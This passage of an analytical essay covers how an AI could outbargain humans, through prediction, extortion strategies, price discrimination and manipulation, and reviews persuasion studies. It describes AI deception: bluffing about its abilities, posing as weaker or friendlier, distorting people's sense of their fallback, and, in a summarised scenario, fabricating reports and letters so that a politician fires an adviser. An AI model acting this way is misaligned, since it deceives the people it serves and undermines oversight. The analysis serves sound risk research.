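| Authority | Users will defer to an assistant that they believe is smarter | None |

The evidence for the information asymmetry is good. The familiarity result counts less against Rosenberg's argument than it appears to, because the AIs knew people only from a form those people had just filled in, which listed their opinion, their reasons and, in later experiments, facts such as age and education. An assistant that had spent two years helping someone with work, money and a divorce would know far more. Rosenberg's emotional, continuity and authority asymmetries are plausible but remain untested. They depend on long relationships or on voice and video, so brief text conversations with strangers were unlikely to reveal them.

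### Where experience runs out

An AI can learn only from recorded results, and the results that are quickest to record are often the wrong ones to learn from. The reward model learned from ratings that people gave right after talking. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later, but the reward model had no data on which arguments had a lasting effect. Similarly, a landlord's AI trained on lease signatures will get good at getting tenants to sign, including those who can't keep paying the rent.

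Even a complete record omits what would have happened otherwise. If a tenant accepts a rent rise of £80, the AI doesn't find out whether they would have accepted £100. It could vary its offers at random and compare the results across thousands of flats.

Important negotiations are too rare for an AI to learn from millions of them, and they differ from ordinary conversations. People in the experiments lost nothing by changing a rating on a scale, whereas a minister deciding whether to give up a weapons programme has advisers, weeks to think and a great deal to lose. Millions of conversations about rent might teach an AI how people generally behave under pressure, but nobody has tested how much of that would apply to such a negotiation.

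The other side learns too. Once enough tenants have heard that another applicant is coming at five o'clock, the line stops working, and the records of its success become misleading. Galanter had heard that lawyers for people injured in car crashes share what earlier cases settled for, which gives their one-shot clients some of the repeat player's knowledge. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* explains that Galanter thought the most promising reform was to organise one-shotters into groups that could act together. A tenants' union could use AI to pool every offer its members received. It would probably have fewer records than the landlord, but by the earlier arithmetic even a thousand offers would be enough to estimate the usual terms quite precisely.

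One-shotters also have an advantage over repeat players because they don't expect to deal with the other side again and can do as much harm as possible without fear of reprisal. Galanter thought that a reputation for being irrational could also help them bargain. A tenant who is leaving the city might credibly threaten to spend a year's savings on a hopeless lawsuit, but the threat loses its value if the landlord's AI can detect a bluff.

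## What it is worth to predict the other side

A landlord's AI that can detect a bluff can estimate the most the tenant would pay. A one-off sale shows what such an estimate is worth. The seller has an item that cost nothing to make, and one buyer wants it. The most the buyer would pay, called the buyer's value, is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses it.

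A seller who knows nothing more should ask £50. Half of buyers accept, so the seller earns £25 per buyer on average. Those who accept gain £25 each on average, or £12.50 averaged over all buyers. Another £12.50 is lost because buyers with values below £50 go without something that would cost nothing to supply.

Suppose an AI can predict which half of the range the buyer's value lies in. The best price is then £25 for a buyer in the lower half. It is still £50 for a buyer in the upper half, because a higher price would lose more from missed sales than it would gain from the remaining ones. The table shows average results for this prediction and for finer ones.

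| What the seller knows | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Lost for lack of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full range | £25.0 | £12.5 | £12.5 |
| Which half | £31.3 | £15.6 | £3.1 |
| Which quarter | £39.1 | £10.2 | £0.8 |
| Which tenth | £45.3 | £4.6 | £0.1 |
| The exact value | £50.0 | £0 | £0 |

Both sides gain when the seller knows which half of the range a buyer's value falls in. Buyers with low values get an offer that some of them can accept, and buyers with high values pay no more than before. Finer predictions mostly raise the price for people who would have bought anyway. A seller who knows that a value lies between £75 and £100 asks £75, and the buyer gains only the excess over £75. Except at the very bottom of the range, buyers gain on average half the width of the seller's remaining uncertainty, so they gain nothing when the seller can predict their value exactly.

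Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every outcome that such predictions can produce in a market with one seller. The seller can always ignore the information, so here it never earns less than £25. Buyers can refuse to buy, so they never lose. The two sides together can't gain more than £50. Any outcome within those three limits is possible if buyers are sorted into groups in the right way. Buyers could therefore get as much as £25, twice what they get from a seller without predictions, or nothing, even if the seller earns no more than before.

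The effect on buyers therefore depends on which facts the seller learns. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with five equally common kinds of buyer, who value the product at £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5. A seller who can't tell them apart charges £3, earns an average of £1.80 per buyer and leaves buyers an average gain of 60p. Suppose the seller then learns which buyers belong to a group with five £1 buyers for every one of each other kind. For every nine buyers in this group, a price of £1 sells to all nine and a price of £3 sells to three. Both prices bring in £9, so the seller loses nothing by charging £1. Sorting the remaining buyers in a similar way doubles buyers' average gain to £1.20, while the seller still earns £1.80 per buyer.

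That result would come about only if whoever sorts the customers wanted it. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might sort customers this way under pressure from regulators, but a company that sells its data to sellers has a strong incentive to sell as much as it can. Even a benevolent company would have to put people who value the item equally into groups that pay different prices, so buyers would still have a reason to hide how much they would pay. The result also assumes that the item's quality is fixed. *Screening and Segmenting*, by Heumann, Bergemann and Wang, identifies conditions under which any sorting harms buyers once the seller can adjust quality as well as price.

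Exact prediction lets the seller take the buyer's entire gain in this example only because the seller can also name a final price and refuse to haggle. If both sides knew the buyer's value and had equal bargaining power, Nash's rule would split that value evenly, and the buyer would gain £25 on average, more than in any row of the table.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In many dealings neither side can make a final offer, because the two will meet again and each can reward or punish the other. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but over many rounds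 both do better by cooperating.

Researchers generally assumed that neither player could force an unfair split on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. In one of their examples, the extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 (about 85%) if both players cooperated
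- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated
- 7/26 (about 27%) if only the other player cooperated
- 0 if both defected

The extortioner's long-run average score exceeds 1 point a round by three times as much as the other player's does, whatever the other player does. A victim who always cooperates averages 1.91 points, compared with 1 for a victim who never cooperates. The extortioner averages 3.73 against a victim who always cooperates, by defecting in 4 of every 11 rounds. Against this strategy, the victim scores highest by always cooperating, which also maximizes the extortioner's score. In bargaining terms, 1 point each is the disagreement point, and the extortioner takes three-quarters of the combined gains above it.

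An extortioner can demand more than three times the victim's gain, but the victim's best possible score then falls towards 1, so the victim has less reason to cooperate. Other strategies in the same family fix the opponent's score at any chosen number between 1 and 3, whatever the opponent does. Two players who understood this could agree to fix each other's scores at 3.

The strategy requires no prediction and hardly any experience. Press and Dyson proved that a player with a longer memory gains no advantage over one who remembers a single round, so long as the game stays the same. But the extortioner does need to predict how the victim will respond. Some players adjust towards whatever earns them more, and Press and Dyson note that the extortioner can leave the strategy running unattended against them. Others realise that the extortioner could change course, and may refuse to cooperate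 until it does. Both sides then lose, and the outcome depends on who gives in first.

### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 German students. Each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program without knowing it was one. Half faced an extortionate program, and half faced a generous one that gave them an incentive to cooperate but was not designed to earn more than they did. Against either program, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

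The extortioners earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners because students cooperated with them more often, in 68% of rounds compared with 34%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. Against the harsher extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often gave up about 1.1 cents a round and cost the extortioner 2.9 cents.

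That result is encouraging for a weaker party, but it may depend on people thinking they face another person. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game and telling some students that their opponent was a computer. When students knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the two programs about equally often. Over the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. Extortion did not beat generosity in shorter games, or in long games where students didn't know their opponent was a computer.

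People may care less about fairness when a machine treats them badly. Or they may have worked out that punishing a program that can't change its behaviour is pointless. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters for a superintelligent AI because it could notice resistance and respond to it.

An exit option also makes extortion pay. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* includes a version of the game in which the stronger player could replace a partner. Of the 29 stronger players, 13 behaved extortionately and averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for the rest. The extortionate players' partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The players chose whether to extort, so some of the difference may reflect who they were paired with.

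The extortioners in the German experiment lost money because they treated every student alike. An AI that could predict who would resist could be generous to those people and extort the others.

### Predicting choices in experiments

The broadest attempt to predict people's choices is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, which ranged from gambling games to memory tests. The extra training took about five days on a single chip.

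Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave an average probability of about 64% to the choice a person went on to make (a geometric average, calculated from the published scores). The average was 57% for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It could also predict choices when researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. In four economic games, it predicted people's responses correctly 64% of the time.

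Predicting one choice at a time can make a model look better than it is. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game with two slot machines, in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always expects the player to repeat the last choice will be right most of the time, but will miss the player's change of machine. When Centaur played the game with its own choices fed back to it, in some runs it never changed machines. In a card-sorting test outside its training, a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did.

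This weakness matters a good deal in bargaining. The landlord's AI needs to predict which offer will change the tenant's mind, and it gains little from predicting that a tenant who has refused three offers will refuse a similar fourth. To rehearse a whole negotiation, it also has to simulate many steps without a real person to correct it.

Other critics object to Centaur as an account of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A seller doesn't need a theory of the mind to predict what someone will pay, but a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons is more likely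 to fail in a situation unlike those in its training data, such as a major treaty negotiation.

### Predicting strategic choices

Bargaining requires people to think about what the other side will do. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,416 simple two-player games, in which each player chooses between two options and the two choices together determine what both earn. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 Americans, who played each of their games once and got no feedback between games. They tested how well different models predicted the share of people who would choose each option in games the models hadn't been trained on.

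A neural network explained 92% of the variation between games. The best of the conventional theories, which allow for mistakes, caution and limited thinking ahead, explained 79%. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to the other, explained 22%. Zhu and colleagues examined what the network had learned and found that people's mistakes depended heavily on how complicated the game was. They built an index of complexity from features such as how unequal the payoffs were and how many steps of reasoning a player needed. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that scored higher on the index, felt less sure of their answers and responded less to differences in what the options were worth. An AI free to design an offer could use an index like this to find terms that people would probably misjudge.

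The 92% figure applies to crowds. If 70% of people choose the first option in a game, a perfect model of the crowd will predict 70%, but anyone who uses it to guess one stranger's choice will still be wrong 30% of the time.

A player who meets the same opponent repeatedly can learn that opponent's habits. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI do this at rock-paper-scissors. It used records of 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 simple programs with exploitable patterns, and had language models play the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against programs with fixed patterns, although neither people nor models managed to exploit the most complicated one. An automated search then looked for short programs that reproduced each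 player's choices. The programs that best matched the strongest AI kept a more detailed record of the opponent's moves than those that best matched people. No AI played a person in this study, so it doesn't show how predictable people would be to these models. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested.

The training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use seems to make it worse at predicting hard bargaining. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. In each pair, one model had only learned to predict text, and the other had been trained further to give answers that people approve of, which the paper calls alignment. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining over money, negotiating prices, judging a seller's claims and playing repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

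The raw model's predictions tracked people's decisions more closely than the approved-answer model's in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. The result was reversed for choices between lotteries, for the first round of the longer games, and for games played only once, where the approved-answer models predicted better about four times as often as the raw ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the extra training teaches a model how people think they should behave. That is a fair guide to a first move, but people bluff and retaliate once they have a history with each other.

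If this holds for the most capable models, it creates another asymmetry, between AI companies and their customers. The leading companies mostly sell the versions trained to give approved answers and keep the raw ones to themselves. A tenant who asks a chatbot what the landlord will do next could get a worse forecast than the chatbot's maker could produce.

### Predicting one particular person

A "digital twin" is a language model used to predict how a specific person would answer, based on what that person has said before. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested twins on 17 decision tasks. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model.

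A twin can score well just by giving the popular answer. If 70% of people say yes to a question, twins that always say yes will be right 70% of the time without capturing any differences between people. A better test is whether people whose twins give higher answers tend to give higher answers themselves. On most questions this correlation was below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than Zhang and Ma would expect by chance.

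The twins also behaved more sensibly than people do. In one vaccine scenario, people typically refuse about 45% of the time, while most models' twins refuse less than 10% of the time. Most models reproduced between five and seven of 16 well-known effects that had appeared in the human data, such as giving different answers when the same choice is described as a gain or a loss. The best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11, so this weakness may not last.

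*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as a particular person would, given that person's Facebook posts. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably help. The models did best with people near the average and often predicted that unusual people were closer to average than they were. The study used old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones might do better with the same posts.

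The kind of information matters more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma's twins predicted answers to a personality test, they got weak results from age, sex and similar facts. With earlier answers closely related to the traits in question, they did almost as well as with everything known about the person.

Personal information should be valuable for persuasion too, and one well-known experiment suggested that it was. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 online. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. (That is like winning 64% of the time in an otherwise even match.) Without the personal information, GPT-4 had no clear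 advantage over humans.

In the much larger British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added only 0.4 percentage points. Their estimate is the better guide to what personalisation adds, because it compares the same AI with and without the information. The 81% figure compares an AI that had the information with human debaters, so it includes every other advantage GPT-4 had. It is also quite uncertain, because the study had only 900 participants. Neither study gave the AI information that would reveal someone's limit in a negotiation, such as their savings or their other offers.

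### Forecasting events

A party that can foresee events has a better idea of what will happen if talks fail. For example, a landlord who correctly expects rents to fall next year should settle now, while a tenant who expects the same should wait.

AI has caught up with very good human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that was open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). No AI had won the tournament before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

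These questions concern public events, and both sides of a negotiation can usually buy a similar forecast. Private knowledge is harder to match. An AI with a good model of a government could forecast which terms that government would accept, while the government would be much less able to do the same for the AI.

### What limits prediction

Some of what people do depends on chance. No forecaster can reliably predict a tenant's answer to a rent offer if it depends on the tenant's mood that evening. But a landlord with a thousand flats needs only accurate probabilities to find the most profitable rent, so this unpredictability protects people less than it seems to. Chance is a bigger obstacle for the forecaster in a negotiation that happens once.

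In chaotic systems such as the weather, small forecasting errors grow over time. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Even a superintelligent AI would face this limit. Nobody knows how far politics or markets behave this way, but where they do, more compute and better data would bring rapidly diminishing returns.

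People may also act differently once they know that someone is predicting them. A tenant who learns that the landlord's AI has noticed her child's new school might make a show of asking about flats in other districts. A forecast can still be right when announcing it changes what people do. Suppose an announcement makes some tenants do the opposite, so that if the AI says a share *x* will accept an offer, the share who do accept is 0.8 − 0.5*x*. An announcement of 80% would be wrong, because only 40% would then accept, but an announcement of 53% would come true. Somebody determined to do the opposite of whatever the AI announces can always prove it wrong, but the AI can profit from a forecast without announcing it.

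Randomising is a stronger defence. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability will lose only a third of the time on average, however clever the opponent. Anyone can do this by rolling a die. Without such an aid, people randomise badly. For instance, they favour rock on the first move and tend to switch after losing.

Choosing at random can work for prices too. Suppose the seller knows that an item is worth exactly £80 to the buyer, and would normally charge almost all of it. The buyer instead picks a secret limit at random between £0 and £80 and refuses to pay more. This restores the seller's uncertainty, and the seller's best price is now £40, which the buyer accepts half the time. The buyer gains £20 on average, the seller's average revenue falls from nearly £80 to £20, and the other £40 is lost because half the sales fall through. The method works only if the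 buyer sticks to the limit. A buyer who draws a limit of £30 and is then offered the item for £60 can still gain £20 by ignoring the limit, and an AI that predicts they will do so has no reason to lower its price.

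## How manipulation could change the terms people accept

Prediction helps an AI find the worst terms a person will accept. Manipulation could make the person accept worse ones.

In the earlier example, cooperation yields 100 units, and without a deal humans get 40 and the AI gets 20. An equal split of the surplus leaves humans with 60. If the AI convinces them that they would get only 10 without a deal, they will accept 45 as an equal split, losing 15 units even though their real fallback hasn't changed. They would lose the same amount if they knew their own fallback but overestimated the AI's by 30.

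| What humans believe | Apparent surplus | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Their own fallback is 10 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| The AI's fallback is 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Both of these falsehoods | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In the last row, humans accept 30 when they could get 40 by refusing. The apparent surplus happens to equal the real one, so the deal would look like a fair split.

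Humans lose more from misjudging their own fallback when the AI also bargains hard. If it takes 90% of the surplus, humans who believe their fallback is 10 lose 27 units instead of 15. Even a much smaller lie, that their fallback is 35, would lead them to accept 39.5, which is slightly less than they could get by walking away.

### Where manipulation can enter a bargain

People can't look up what would happen if talks failed, so they rely on forecasts. An AI could distort those forecasts without inventing anything. A tenant who hears only about flats that went to other applicants will underestimate the chance of finding a flat.

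People can also be wrong about the AI's abilities and aims. An AI that still needed human technicians could bluff that it didn't, which would make its fallback look better than it is. It could also pretend to be friendlier than it is, or pretend to be weaker so that people see no need for precautions. Suppose it offers humans 60 units but has a 50% chance of keeping its word, and they get 10 if it doesn't. The offer is worth 35 on average, so humans who trust the AI completely will accept a deal they should refuse.

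An AI could instead change what people want. Suppose 15 of the 60 units come from a veto over how the AI uses its power. If the AI persuades people that the veto is a chore, they will give it up without asking for anything in return. They may be content afterwards, and a calculation based on their new preferences would show no loss. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so neither the change nor their contentment shows whether the AI manipulated them.

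Most people leave large negotiations to representatives such as a union, a lawyer or a government. An AI could mislead the few people negotiating, or it could turn the public against a representative who was bargaining well. Either might be much easier than changing millions of people's minds about the deal itself.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, so in the researchers' view it wrongs people even when it fails. They therefore measured how often a model tried to manipulate (propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

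Nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants considered a public policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two made-up health supplements. In one case, the choice was between a sleeping tablet that worked fast but left people groggy in the morning and one that worked more slowly but didn't.

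Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100, and then a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations it had instructions not to deceive or make things up, and in the other half it had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it with a small bonus. They could donate it to a campaign group, invest it in line with their chosen strategy or spend it on a trial of the supplement. (The groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

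The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. The figures for switching sides cover only people who began on the opposite side from the one the AI or the cards favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
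| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where the AI also changed what people did with their money. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. On health, only the AI with manipulative instructions got more people to switch than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick to its script, and people did find it repetitive and unhelpful on those topics.

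Another AI measured Gemini's propensity to manipulate by checking the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false promises, false urgency, and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. In simulated conversations where Gemini only had to help someone decide, the figure was 1.9%. These percentages are approximate because the checking AI was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline ones.

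The manipulative instructions more than tripled the share of replies containing these tactics, but they made no clear difference to how many people changed their minds about a policy. Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it blamed other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

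The study doesn't show how much manipulation adds to fair persuasion, because its measure of efficacy includes the effects of both. Some people may have switched funds because the conversation helped them understand the options better. But both versions of the AI concealed their goal, so even a reply that used none of the eight tactics was part of a hidden attempt to steer someone. A regulator trying to protect tenants could search the landlord's messages for guilt trips and false deadlines, but a polite, one-sided case might persuade tenants almost as well.

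Results from one setting may not apply to another. The effects varied between finance, health and policy, and outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The study also did not test negotiation. The closest task was probably choosing a fund, in which people compared uncertain prospects, much as they would when comparing an offer with their fallback.

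### Conversations with voters in three countries

A preference between presidential candidates might be harder to change than a view about an unfamiliar fund. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI could change candidate preferences. During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to what participants knew was an AI, which supported one of the leading candidates. According to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video ads do, and the AI persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

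In the American experiment, some months before the 2024 election, the researchers tried to move Kamala Harris supporters towards Donald Trump and Trump supporters towards Harris. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the chatbot conversations averaged about six minutes and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. A single ad moves few voters, so most participants may have kept their candidate, but an effect of that size would matter in a close election if an AI could get enough people to talk to it. People who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to persuasion than those who would refuse.

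### The trusted adviser

In these experiments, a stranger makes a case for something and then disappears. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, argues that a powerful AI whose aims conflict with ours would instead be like an adviser who has been right for years, and that most people would never notice its occasional falsehoods.

In the essay's example, a busy politician's AI wants to get rid of a human adviser. The AI reports that the adviser has been secretly undermining the politician. Over the next month, a think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy advice was poor, and constituents write in about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The politician doesn't know that the AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the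 weakest arguments it can find. The politician also remembers ignoring the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

According to the essay, an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dismissing a loyal adviser, but probably couldn't persuade them that 1 + 1 = 3. A few slightly crazy decisions could still ruin a bargaining position, especially if one of them removes the best negotiator.

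An AI's good record offers little protection against a rare but important lie. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 claims, and all are true except one lie that matters. A politician who checks 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of checking the lie, and will probably conclude that the AI is completely reliable. Checking the most consequential claims would work better, if the politician could identify them and check them without the AI.

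Corroboration can mislead people too. Suppose six independent sources report the adviser's betrayal, and each is twice as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. Together they multiply the odds that it happened by 64. If all six instead got the story from the same AI, they multiply the odds only by two. Someone who doesn't know about the common source will be far too confident that the betrayal happened.

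The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The AI is trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods, either because it seeks power or because someone tampered with its training, and its developers haven't managed to prevent this.
- It is so useful that officials who distrust it fall behind those who rely on it.
- It influences much of what officials and the people around them read.
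- Rival AIs collude with it, or are in no position to expose it.
- Nobody has taken serious precautions.

The essay presents its scenario as a pessimistic one. Its assumption about usefulness is reasonable for a superintelligent AI, and it partly limits the danger, because an AI that needs to keep people's trust can't lie to them often. The assumption about rival AIs is much less certain. An honest AI of similar ability, with access to the same records, could point out that the think tank's report was fabricated. The essay argues that the politician might dismiss this as an ordinary error, give up on working out which AI to believe, or start trusting one of them for no good reason. These are all possible, but the politician might also investigate and find the lie.

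### Little sign of it in the world

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters may support this, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside experiments and found hardly any.

The main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Tadepalli would have expected a late swing to the Republicans if the ads had worked, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion by AI, because many things affect an election and AI-generated ads, like other ads, can't answer a viewer's objections.

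Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 targeted. An hour is several times longer than the conversations in the experiments, so the chatbot had plenty of time to persuade those few, but the campaign struggled to get voters to reply.

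Tadepalli's other main example is foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far such operations spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these operations used much older models than the recent experiments, and OpenAI can report only on operations it detects.

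*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention and inventing ideologies. Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in this sense. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, which were few and rather contrived.

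One of Linch's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts changed more minds than 98% of human users did. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the same model's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim. Academic experiments rarely allow such lies, so they may underestimate what an unscrupulous AI could do. However, the forum was an unusually easy place to persuade people, because its users come to hear opposing arguments.

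### Would the obstacles stop a superintelligent AI?

Lack of attention is the best explanation for the failures so far. Tadepalli points out that people in experiments volunteer to listen, while a canvasser has to start talking before the door closes. AISI also says it is unclear how many people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside a study. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part, and cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the AI's text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on finding people who will listen.

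This obstacle is already shrinking, because people now go to chatbots with questions. Marketplace describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race chatbots didn't seem to recognise. The candidate got profiles for everyone in the race onto the election website Ballotpedia so that chatbots would have information about it. An AI that voters consult before they vote already has their attention. The need to get people's attention protects them even less in a negotiation, because a government bargaining with an AI has to read its offers.

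Settled views are a second obstacle. Tadepalli suspects that experiment volunteers don't hold their opinions very strongly, and Simon thinks that changing an established view is harder than getting attention. Yet conspiracy theorists tend to hold their beliefs firmly, and Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced those beliefs by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. The AI was arguing for the truth, though, so the result may not carry over to falsehoods. A superintelligent AI might also leave strong convictions alone. It wouldn't have to persuade a government to stop valuing independence if it could persuade the government that a particular clause was harmless.

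People in experiments tend to treat the AI as a reliable source, whereas anyone reading a message from the landlord's AI knows whose side it is on. That suspicion would also be sensible against a superintelligent AI, and people could maintain it by refusing to take advice from the system they are bargaining with. This would be much harder if the same AI, or copies of it, also did their research, summarised their post and advised their allies. According to the essay on misaligned AIs, people who stay suspicious will lose out to people who don't, because checking everything is slow. But the delay might be well worth it in a negotiation that lasts months and whose outcome matters for decades.

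Competing messages limit persuasion in elections, where voters hear from both sides and from friends, relatives and journalists. Competing messages probably don't explain much of what happened in the midterms, because so much of the spending on AI ads came from one party. Even critics able to expose a superintelligent AI's errors would have to reach the people making the decision. A single AI that filtered what those people saw could block the critics' messages without arguing with them.

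Slow adoption is the obstacle least likely to last. An AI can't become a trusted adviser to officials who don't use it, but in January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Delay could still matter if AI improves very quickly. In the essay's scenario, AI makes AI research a hundred times faster. A government could then be negotiating with a superintelligent AI while its ministers still took most of their advice from people.

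## What happens when unequal negotiators bargain

Researchers have paired stronger and weaker negotiators and compared the deals they made. Most of these experiments used language models on one or both sides, and none involved a government negotiating with a superintelligent AI.

Some of the experiments measure the share of the surplus that each side takes. Others measure efficiency, which is how much of the possible surplus a deal creates. If a tenant would pay £40 more a month to keep a cat and the landlord would allow it for £10, a lease that bans pets wastes £30 a month, whatever the rent. A few experiments also test whether the side that did worse noticed.

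### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had AI agents trade its employees' belongings (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English on the company's chat system, without consulting anyone.

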